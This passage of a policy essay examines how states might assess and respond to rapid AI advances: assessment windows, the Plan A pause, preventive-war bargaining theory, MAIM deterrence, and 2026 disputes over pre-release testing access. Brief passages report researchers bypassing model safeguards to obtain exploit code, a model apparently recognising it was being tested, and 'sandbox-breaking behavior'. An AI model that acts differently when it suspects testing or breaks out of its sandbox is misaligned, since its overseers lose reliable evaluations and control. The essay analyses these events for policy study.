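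For a state worried about the assessment window, the model's most important simplification is that every finding is true, public and immediately understood. A real government would have to test and judge its inspectors' findings. Gan does allow for a delay before the restart. A one-month delay brings the last workable date forward from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay brings it to month 10.9. The ministry in the earlier example needs 75 days after it learns of a model. Interpolating from the table, a delay of that length would end the agreement at around month nine.

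### What Plan A would require

Gan's model is a test for Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out as a year-by-year scenario. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and start again in 2040. AI Futures Project staff recommend this plan but do not predict that it will happen. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that one of their reasons for slowing down is that governments would otherwise have too little time to work out policy.

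The two governments would need to know where almost all AI chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how this would work. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design or make them. They would trace existing chips through sales records, and the plan estimates that they could find about 98.5%. All these chips would go into data centres that the other side's inspectors can audit, using monitoring technology that would take one or two years to get ready. Developers would also have to publish their AI research.

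These measures respond to a different kind of cheating from the one in Gan's model, where the follower secretly runs its normal national programme. That would be very hard to hide under Plan A, whose authors worry more about a small project on chips that inspectors never found. *additional research for plan a* quotes their estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence, if it began a year before the deal. Astral Codex Ten reports their calculation that a hidden project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

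Gan's model gives some reason to doubt that small projects are so slow. The follower in the model copies so much that its own research amounts to what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, yet it catches up within a year. A hidden project under Plan A could also copy a lot, since the research would be public. The comparison is rough, because the weights would stay secret and Plan A deals with a later, more advanced stage of AI.

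The growth of compute that drives Gan's result is also a problem for Plan A. A co-author writes in *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* that chips built during a slowdown are "dry tinder", because they would make a new race faster and more dangerous if the deal collapsed. Plan A therefore proposes building new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could defend its machines so close to its rival, so if the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own before the other could seize them. Both would then be back to smaller stocks of chips agreed beforehand. This would make an open breakdown less dangerous, but it would do little about an undetected breach.

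The same co-author cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years, and puts the risk from a hidden project at around 20%. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it will happen at 5–20%.

A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example and nearly twice the 31.8 months with cheaper monitoring. Plan A would therefore need either monitoring that becomes cheaper or faster during the pause or a limit on how much usable compute each side accumulates. The AI Futures Project accepts the risk because it estimates that the United States could pause alone for at most about a year without losing its lead, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

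### Three ways an arrangement could help

Unlike Plan A, a sharing agreement would let both sides continue their research. It could help a government that is short of time start its assessment earlier, complete it faster, or lose less when time runs out.

In the example with the larger jump, the ministry was 45 days late. If it had learned about the new model on day 45 instead of day 90, through a duty to report such models, it could have followed its usual procedure and finished on day 120, just in time.

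Faster assessment alone would not have been enough, because the ministry would have had to cut the 45 days it spent on testing, judging and deciding to zero. It could have combined the two remedies, for instance by learning of the model on day 60 and testing it in 15 days with the developer's help. Speed also matters when inspectors find a breach of an agreement. In Gan's model, a government that could respond to a finding in one month instead of two and a half could keep an agreement going nearly six months longer.

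Reducing the loss helps even if the ministry is late. Its power grid would still be exposed from day 120 to day 165, but the rival could do less damage if the grid's operators had already used a similar model to find and fix weaknesses. These repairs would also help if the ministry's tests gave the wrong answer.

Governments can do some of this without any agreement. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, urge the United States to see more of the automated AI research inside companies, improve its ability to understand and respond to that research, and make society more resilient to disruption. The full report from their think tank, the Institute for Progress, also recommends using the American dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. A government acting alone can prepare its own testers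 and defences, but it cannot make a foreign developer report a model early.

The remedies also differ in how much the leader gives up. Telling a rival that an AI model exists reveals little about the technology behind it. Sharing research would increase diffusion, and in Gan's model a 10% increase in diffusion shortens the follower's catch-up time by about 0.6 months, which would leave the leader that much less time to respond to a breach.

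## Why a short window pushes states to race or attack

A government that expects a rival to pull ahead in AI can wait, speed up its own programme or try to stop the rival's, possibly by attacking. War does so much damage to both sides that some settlement would nearly always leave them better off. Political scientists' explanation for why states sometimes attack anyway depends on how fast power is shifting.

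### The bargaining theory of preventive war

James Fearon set out the theory in 1995, and Robert Powell extended it in 2006. Suppose two states want something that yields 10 points of benefit a year for ten years, or 100 in all. Either can start a war at the beginning of any year. The winner takes all the remaining benefit, and each side loses 10 points by fighting. One state is declining, so it would have a 60% chance of winning today but a lower chance later.

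An attack today is worth 50 points to the declining state (60 − 10) and 30 to its rising rival (40 − 10). Both would therefore prefer any peaceful split that gave the declining state between 50 and 70 points.

Now suppose both know that the declining state's chance of winning will drop to 24% after the first year and stay there. The rising state can hand over all 10 points of the first year's benefit. But from the second year it could expect 58.4 points from a war (76% of the remaining 90, minus 10), so it will leave the declining state at most 31.6. The declining state can therefore get at most 41.6 points by waiting, so it attacks. The rising state would promise it 50 points to prevent this, but both know that it would gain by breaking the promise a year later, which is called the commitment problem.

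A slower shift leaves time for compensation, so the declining state can end up just as weak without a war. If its chance of winning falls by four percentage points a year, it still reaches 24% in the tenth year. But an attack at the start of the second year would be worth 40.4 points to that state, so the rising state need only give up 9.6 points in the first year to make waiting as good as attacking. The rising state has to give up 8.8 points in the second year and less each year after that.

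The size of the shift and the losses expected from war matter too. A sudden drop to 56% would be harmless, because it is no bigger than the first step of the slow decline. If each side expected to lose 55 points in a war instead of 10, an attack today would be worth only 5 points, so the declining state would do better to take the first year's 10 points and accept whatever followed.

A state that gains an AI advantage might compensate others with trade, security guarantees or use of the model itself, but governments would probably need months to negotiate any of these. If the advantage arrives in weeks, the rising state can offer little except promises. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues, for example, that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) likewise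 describes preventive war as particularly plausible if a state cannot credibly commit not to use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to dominate others.

Fearon's theory also covers wars that begin because states disagree about their relative strength. Each has private information and a reason to bluff, so both may expect to win. Rendall and colleagues think AI could make this more common, partly because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its systems.

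In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the American research organisation RAND, participants considered the possibility that China would reach AGI before any American company. They wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether this would give China a durable advantage. Their own views on that question affected how seriously they considered responses that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

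Most governments would probably race before they attacked, because racing is cheaper and easier to reverse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for racing, but they present it as a prisoner's dilemma. In that dilemma, as in Gan's model without monitoring, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A short window adds to the pressure, because a state that waits to see whether its rival is racing may find out too late to catch up.

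Racing may also make an attack more likely. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If rivals believe this too, a race makes war between great powers more likely.

### When states might attack AI projects

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply the theory to AI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in the final version of their RAND study:

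- **The expected shift in power.** The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that these will come quickly and last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a follower can hope to catch up.
- **How well an attack would work.** A few enormous data centres would make easy targets. Dispersed, hardened and duplicated ones would make an attack harder and more expensive.
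- **What an attack would cost.** Leaders are more likely to take the risk if they think they can avoid escalation to a general war.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** This includes the fear that the rival will make extreme demands once it is stronger. A government that expects to fight anyway has less to lose by fighting early.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what the technology can do and might have new ways to attack, while a state without it would be acting on a forecast. But a monopoly does not make an attack inevitable. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly.

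The case for sharing mostly concerns the follower's fear of the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the leader's fear of losing its monopoly matters at least as much, which complicates that case. The leader would have to commit to giving up part of its monopoly, and an agreement would have to secure that commitment before the leader had a monopoly to defend.

Clark also infers from the study that leaders who take powerful AI seriously are more likely to use force. Better assessment would therefore calm a government that had exaggerated the threat, but might alarm one that had underestimated it.

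### Protection, threats and reassurance

Karl Mueller of RAND argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a motive alone does not start a war. A government must also decide that an attack would work and that it could accept the consequences. It would have plenty of targets, including data centres, chip factories, power stations, the models themselves and the people who build them. Its options would include missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. Mueller groups the ways of discouraging such attacks into three strategies.

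The first is to protect, which a state can do by hiding, hardening or defending its AI facilities, or by building spare ones. These measures do not depend on anyone believing a threat or a promise, but the state has to pay for them in advance and they may slow its own AI progress. An attacker can also look for whatever remains exposed. Mueller also includes in this strategy strikes on a rival's offensive capabilities before the rival can use them, which could themselves start a major war.

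A state can also try to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. This probably works well against a large attack on American or Chinese infrastructure, because both countries have nuclear weapons. It works less well against limited attacks, because a state that is losing the race might accept damage to its own AI industry if its rival's suffered more. It also works less well against secret attacks, because the victim may be unable to establish who was responsible.

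The remaining strategy, which Mueller calls "reassure and reward", makes peace more attractive. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. Possible remedies include technology exchange between American and Chinese firms, greater transparency, and even deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack. But reputations change slowly, and a state can break a promise of rewards just as it can fail to carry out a threat. Mueller therefore thinks rewards work best when they continue only while the recipient behaves well.

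Pre-agreed sharing is a form of reassurance, which has a serious drawback according to Mueller. Sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious and hostile, but it also tends to strengthen the rival's ability to attack. For example, a model that helps a follower find weaknesses in its own power grid could also help it find them in the leader's. Mueller prefers measures that avoid this trade-off. Better ways of tracing cyberattacks, for instance, deter attackers without threatening anyone else.

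China may not want to attack. It could let American companies reach AGI first, obtain the results through espionage and rely on being better than the United States at using them. In that case, an attack would damage the research China hoped to copy.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy that relies mainly on threats, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, describes how it would work. If one state made a bid for dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might covertly interfere with the training of a model or, at the extreme, destroy data centres. Because every state would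 expect this response, none would make the bid.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would have reason to act whether they expected the leader to keep or lose control of its superintelligence. In the bargaining example, the declining state could use sabotage to stop its chances from dropping, so it would not have to trust the rising state's promise.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues reply that the threat is not credible. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence on the rival's progress would also be too unreliable to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike, so the threat might encourage it to hurry. Mazarr and the other critics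 fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side constantly searches for signs that the other is about to win.

The point about hundreds of targets applies most strongly to missile strikes. A cyberattack on a single training run would need to reach only one project. But an attack small enough to keep secret might cause only a short delay before the developer could start again.

The objection that there is no threshold is harder to answer. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a related criticism, that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the strategy's proponents admit. The think tank IAPS is more optimistic about observation. Its *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will track American projects closely, because American security is unlikely to keep Chinese intelligence out.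 But it adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Even a government with excellent intelligence could therefore disagree with its rival about whether that rival was close to superintelligence.

Sabotage has to happen before the rival can use its superintelligence, so a state that expects rapid progress, and therefore a short window, must act on earlier and more ambiguous signs.

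RAND objects that MAIM's threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers, defending MAIM, replies that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that its rivals are defending themselves. This may be right about who would be to blame, but a government would still have to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial training run.

Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, suggests a partial solution. He distinguishes a preventive strike from a threat to enforce agreed safety and security standards, because the latter depends on somebody having broken a defined rule. He would reserve military threats for extreme violations and rely first on milder penalties, such as cutting off chips. Such an agreement would supply the missing threshold, although the two sides could still disagree about whether anyone had crossed it.

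### Whether more time is safer

The bargaining example suggests that slow change is safer than fast change, but in the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a long approach to AGI is the greater danger. As long as states cannot see what their rivals have, they assume the worst and may strike early for fear of facing a stronger enemy later. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

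Kreps would shorten this period by moving quickly and openly. Governments should share test results and estimates of the compute they are using, but they need not reveal how their models work. Once AGI arrives, it might help leaders predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. Kreps concedes that openness has its own prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may lose out.

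Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Many forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research as early as 2027. If they are right, little of this long, ambiguous period is left to shorten, and the argument depends mostly on openness.

Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners to stay ahead. In 2025, companies typically reported giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas in 2023 they had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if others did.

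Fast progress also leaves governments little time to learn how to manage a crisis. Brundage notes that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of work on nuclear doctrine, diplomacy and military contacts. With AI, the balance of power could change within weeks or months. A state that believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might then strike on incomplete information.

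The early Cold War cannot settle this dispute. Between 1945 and 1962 the superpowers knew little about each other's forces, as Kreps emphasises, but their weapons were also changing very quickly. Later, they had both better information and more experience.

Cases where progress is fast but visible, or slow but secret, would help separate the two explanations. Kreps would expect fast, visible progress to be relatively calm, while Brundage would expect it to produce accidents and crises. Anthropic's models offer a rough comparison. The company announced Mythos Preview itself, but the public learned of three later models only from METR's report. If the later models turned out to be a similar advance, a much sharper Chinese reaction to them would support Kreps, while about the same reaction would suggest that disclosure matters less than capability.

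Organisers of crisis exercises could run a cleaner test by giving some teams two weeks and full test results, and others six months and only rumours, then comparing how many in each group chose to attack. To test Brundage's claim about corner-cutting, researchers could check whether companies spend less time on safety testing when releases come closer together.

The disagreement arises partly because Kreps is worried about years in which nobody knows what a rival has, while an assessment window starts only when a government learns of a particular advance. If the rival reported the advance earlier, the window would lengthen and the ambiguity would shrink, so Kreps would have little reason to object.

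But even good information and plenty of time would not remove the commitment problem. The declining state in the example attacks because it has a full year's warning and knows exactly what is coming. With no warning, it could not have attacked before the shift. More time for assessment can prevent a war started by mistake. When the threat is real, extra time helps only if the rising state uses it to offer compensation or the declining state uses it to protect itself.

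Secrecy is not necessarily safer, because a government that expects no warning may decide to attack on much weaker evidence, long before its rival has achieved anything.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Fearon doubts that AI would shift power enough to justify a preventive war between nuclear states. In the 2025 collection, Fearon argues that a state with AGI could escape the threat of nuclear retaliation only by destroying all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or by building a nearly perfect defence.

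A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. Even a very capable AI could not give a leader a trustworthy estimate of the chance of success. The target could make the task harder by using decoys and keeping its command systems off outside networks. A perfect missile defence would not rule out retaliation either, because a desperate state could smuggle a bomb into a city.

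North Korea is Fearon's example of how little other advantages matter against a nuclear state. The United States has thousands more warheads and a much larger economy, but it has been unable to invade safely or to force North Korea to give up its weapons. If AGI made one country enormously rich, its rivals' nuclear weapons would protect them in the same way.

In the bargaining example, nuclear weapons would make an attack more harmful to the declining state that launched it and limit how far that state's position could fall. Both changes make waiting more attractive.

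This protection is much stronger for a state's survival than for its lesser interests. Fearon accepts that an advantage in AI could matter in a fight over marginal territory, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, especially if the defender had no time to adapt. Partial improvements in the ability to strike first could also set off a new arms race. A government might not want to risk nuclear war over a cyberattack on its power grid, so it would still need time to prepare for such an attack.

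Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether winning the race would allow complete domination. If it would not, losing would be much less frightening, because the losers would survive and might catch up. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. Even after it arrives, turning new ideas into working factories and weapons could take years. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic makes a slow arrival less likely, but it concerned improvements to models, and armies would still have to turn them into usable weapons.

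These arguments prevent an attack only if leaders accept them. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, but companies that want investment have an incentive to exaggerate it.

### Making less depend on timing

If governments cannot be sure of having enough time, they can try to need less of it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States take this approach instead of trying to win the AI race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster however AI progressed.

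Resilience, like the power grid repairs in the earlier example, helps even when an assessment is late or wrong. Mazarr also puts resilience at the centre of an alternative to MAIM, and combines it with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. In Mazarr's view, the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM would make striking first a policy.

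Stronger data centres do not threaten anyone, but a rival could mistake countermeasures against new weapons for preparations to attack. It is also unclear who would pay. Mueller notes that private companies may resist the loss of efficiency if they see no need for it, and the US government has only limited influence over them. A follower would also have to develop countermeasures with weaker AI than that of the state it fears.

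## Sharing information and early testing access

In the lightest form of sharing, the leader tells followers what its model can do, but the developer keeps the model. The leader might tell them that a new model exists, pass on test results, or let foreign experts test the model before its release. With this information, a follower can build the right defences, even if it has to build them with weaker AI.

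### What a government can learn

A useful notice would state when the developer finished training the model, roughly how much compute the training used and when the developer expects to start using the model. A ministry that received this notice would know to start preparing, but would not know how concerned it should be.

Test results help with that if the ministry knows how the testers got them. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. But the simulated company network that Mythos Preview broke into had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended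 ones.

Mythos Preview also failed an exercise called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The model got stuck on the ordinary computer systems in the exercise, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it attacks industrial equipment and offers little reassurance to a ministry worried about its power grid.

Results go out of date quickly too. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, a result AISI published about five weeks after Anthropic announced the model. Accurate results also don't necessarily calm a rival. Chinese officials could read the British findings from April but were still anxious in August.

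With early testing access, a government's experts can run their own tests. After April, AISI built harder simulated networks with the help of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The models would probably have refused the same requests from an ordinary customer, who would have learned much less.

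Testing a model thoroughly is expensive. AISI warned in July that low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. A government with permission to test a model but little money for computing could therefore be falsely reassured.

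Testers may also not see the model that matters. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes that METR received an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released in November. Anthropic had also kept a newer model for internal use, so even a thorough test of Mythos 5.2 would have missed the company's latest work.

Another difficulty is that some models can apparently tell when they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of this more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how the model will behave in the real world. Testing a model also cannot show what a rival government intends to do with it.

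### What notice on day 0 would change

In the earlier example with the larger jump, the rival could use its model from day 120. The ministry heard of the model on day 90 and needed 75 days to test, decide and act, so it finished on day 165, 45 days late.

With notice on day 0, the ministry could finish on day 75, 45 days early. Its assessment window would run from day 0 to day 90, the last day on which a decision could still take effect in time. Previously it had no window. The whole gain comes from getting notice 90 days sooner, since the ministry works no faster than before.

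This assumes that testing can start at once, but the leader's own agencies may insist on going first. If they take 30 days, the foreign ministry starts testing on day 30 and finishes on day 105, still 15 days early. If they take 90 days, it finishes on day 165, just as late as if it had been told nothing. The ministry could repair known weaknesses while it waited, but it would be guessing which ones mattered.

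On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking for a voluntary system of government testing. Companies would give the federal government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House describes the 30 days as coming before general release, but under the order they come before release to trusted partners, which may happen earlier.

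The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models qualify. This is a kind of trigger, but it helps other countries little, because they cannot see the threshold and the order does not entitle them to be told when a model passes it.

### Access without an agreement

No binding agreement required American companies to show their models to foreign governments in 2026, so that year's events are a reasonable test of how access works when it depends on the companies and the leading country's government.

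It began on 7 April with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving organisations Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Most were companies protecting their own products, so Glasswing mainly helped get flaws fixed and only incidentally helped governments assess the model.

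American agencies knew about Anthropic's Mythos model before the public did. TNW's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that Anthropic had briefed the Commerce Department and CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency, and that the NSA received access. British testers also had the model in April, but nobody has published how long they had it before the announcement. Most other governments apparently had no warning.

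At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations, partly because of the risk of misuse and partly because Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve them without slowing the service for the government, including the NSA. A promise of access would therefore need to include reserved compute. Otherwise, the leader could keep its foreign testers waiting a long time without formally breaking the promise.

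Anthropic nevertheless added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, the day of the executive order. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. The European Union also received an offer of access in early June, after weeks of negotiation.

A week after the expansion, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public got access to Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while only selected partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer.

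Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. It announced this the same day; Chatham House wrongly dates the announcement a day later. In a debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of the House of Lords said the company had less than 90 minutes' notice.

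This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes. The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. If so, the shutdown kept very little from attackers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, although American government testers agreed that the model's safeguards were very strong.

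American officials also worried that some of Anthropic's partners were too close to China. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions a South Korean telecommunications provider.

On 26 June, 14 days after the order, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 at that point.

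OpenAI avoided a shutdown by negotiating with the US government before it released GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shown the White House what the model could do before the release. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI offered the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. CAISI then tested the model further, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and OpenAI launched it publicly on 9 July. Foreign governments had 13 days between the announcement and the public launch, but most could use that time only to read what OpenAI had published. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent, partly because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners.

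### Britain loses its place and regains it

Britain started from a better position than almost any other country. AISI had voluntary arrangements with the main American developers, and a minister told the Lords in June that AISI had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release. The government used what it learned to advise British companies and regulators on their defences.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had the model. Around the same time, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so there was not yet a general ban.

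On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

The policy lasted less than three weeks after those releases. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that AISI was already testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan had lobbied for the change. Asked how long the change would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed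 about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its November release. The length of each test is largely unknown. The British government declines to give a running commentary on the models it is testing, according to a written answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Model | Release in 2026 | Time available to governments outside the United States |
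|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April (announced) | British testing in April; number of days before the announcement unpublished |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June | British testing before release, number of days unpublished; three days of wider access before the order |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June (limited), 9 July (public) | 13 days between announcement and public launch |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None before release |
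| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly none for Britain until American testing was complete |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | British testing before release, number of days unpublished |

The European Union did worse: its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, 93 days after the model was released and nine days after its successor was. In the example with the larger jump, a ministry that started testing on day 93 would finish 48 days too late.

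A British official could not have predicted from one release what would happen at the next. This uncertainty may make planning harder than a short but reliable testing period would. A ministry that knows it will have ten days with every new model can keep a team ready and choose the most urgent tests in advance.

### The case for testing at home first

A senior American official justified the September request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. That claim fits the record reasonably well if the policy was for American testers to go first, but not if it was to exclude everyone else before release, because AISI had tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

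There is a decent security argument for one government testing a model before others do. Every additional tester is another place from which a dangerous model could leak, and a government may want to know what a model can do before it decides who else should have it. The worry about leaks has some basis, since members of a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

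Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute sees a broader motive. McBride thinks the American government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of testing institutes could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

Critics reply that exclusion leaves everyone with worse evidence. Chatham House argues that restricting foreign testing institutes weakens the shared knowledge and trust that countries would need in a global crisis, without making the United States better prepared for one. Miles Brundage called the treatment of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI, which such restrictions would exclude, has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart.

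The events of June give the critics some support. American and British testers and private organisations had all worked on Fable 5 before its release, but Amazon's researchers still found something new. The discovery may have been minor, but it suggests that more testers find more problems.

A security review also takes a limited time, so it can justify making foreign testers wait 30 days but not denying them any access before a release. Letting American agencies start first and allied agencies a few weeks later would address most of the security concern, at least if the allies could keep the model secure.

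Access alone gives testers no control over what happens next. In the June debate, a member of the Lords said that AISI had found ways round the new models' safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued in September that an institute which depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and wanted independent testing to be compulsory.

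The EU's AI Act gives the EU's AI Office published legal powers to demand documents and evaluate models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. The EU's code of practice also asks for "appropriate access" for independent evaluators without defining it. An agreement between states would need to specify which version of the model testers get, whether its safeguards are on, how much compute they can use and how many days they have.

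RUSI adds that exclusion gives other countries a reason to build their own models or rely on Chinese open-weight ones. If enough of them did so, American companies would lose customers and the United States would have less influence over how those countries use AI.

### When openness is dangerous

Britain is an American ally, and the arguments over its access were mostly about who should go first. Sharing with a rival such as China is harder, because whatever would reassure it might also help it attack.

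In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off explains why states rarely agree to limit weapons. Such an agreement works only if each side can see enough of the other's programme to be confident the other is not cheating, but the same information may expose a state's weaknesses. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspections thorough enough to prove disarmament could also have helped the United States to attack.

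Suppose we rate the leader's openness about its model from 0 to 10. The follower needs at least 6 before it stops fearing the model, and the leader cannot go above 4 without endangering itself. No level of openness suits both, even if both sincerely want an agreement. A better method of inspection could help by reassuring the follower at 3, or by making 6 safe for the leader.

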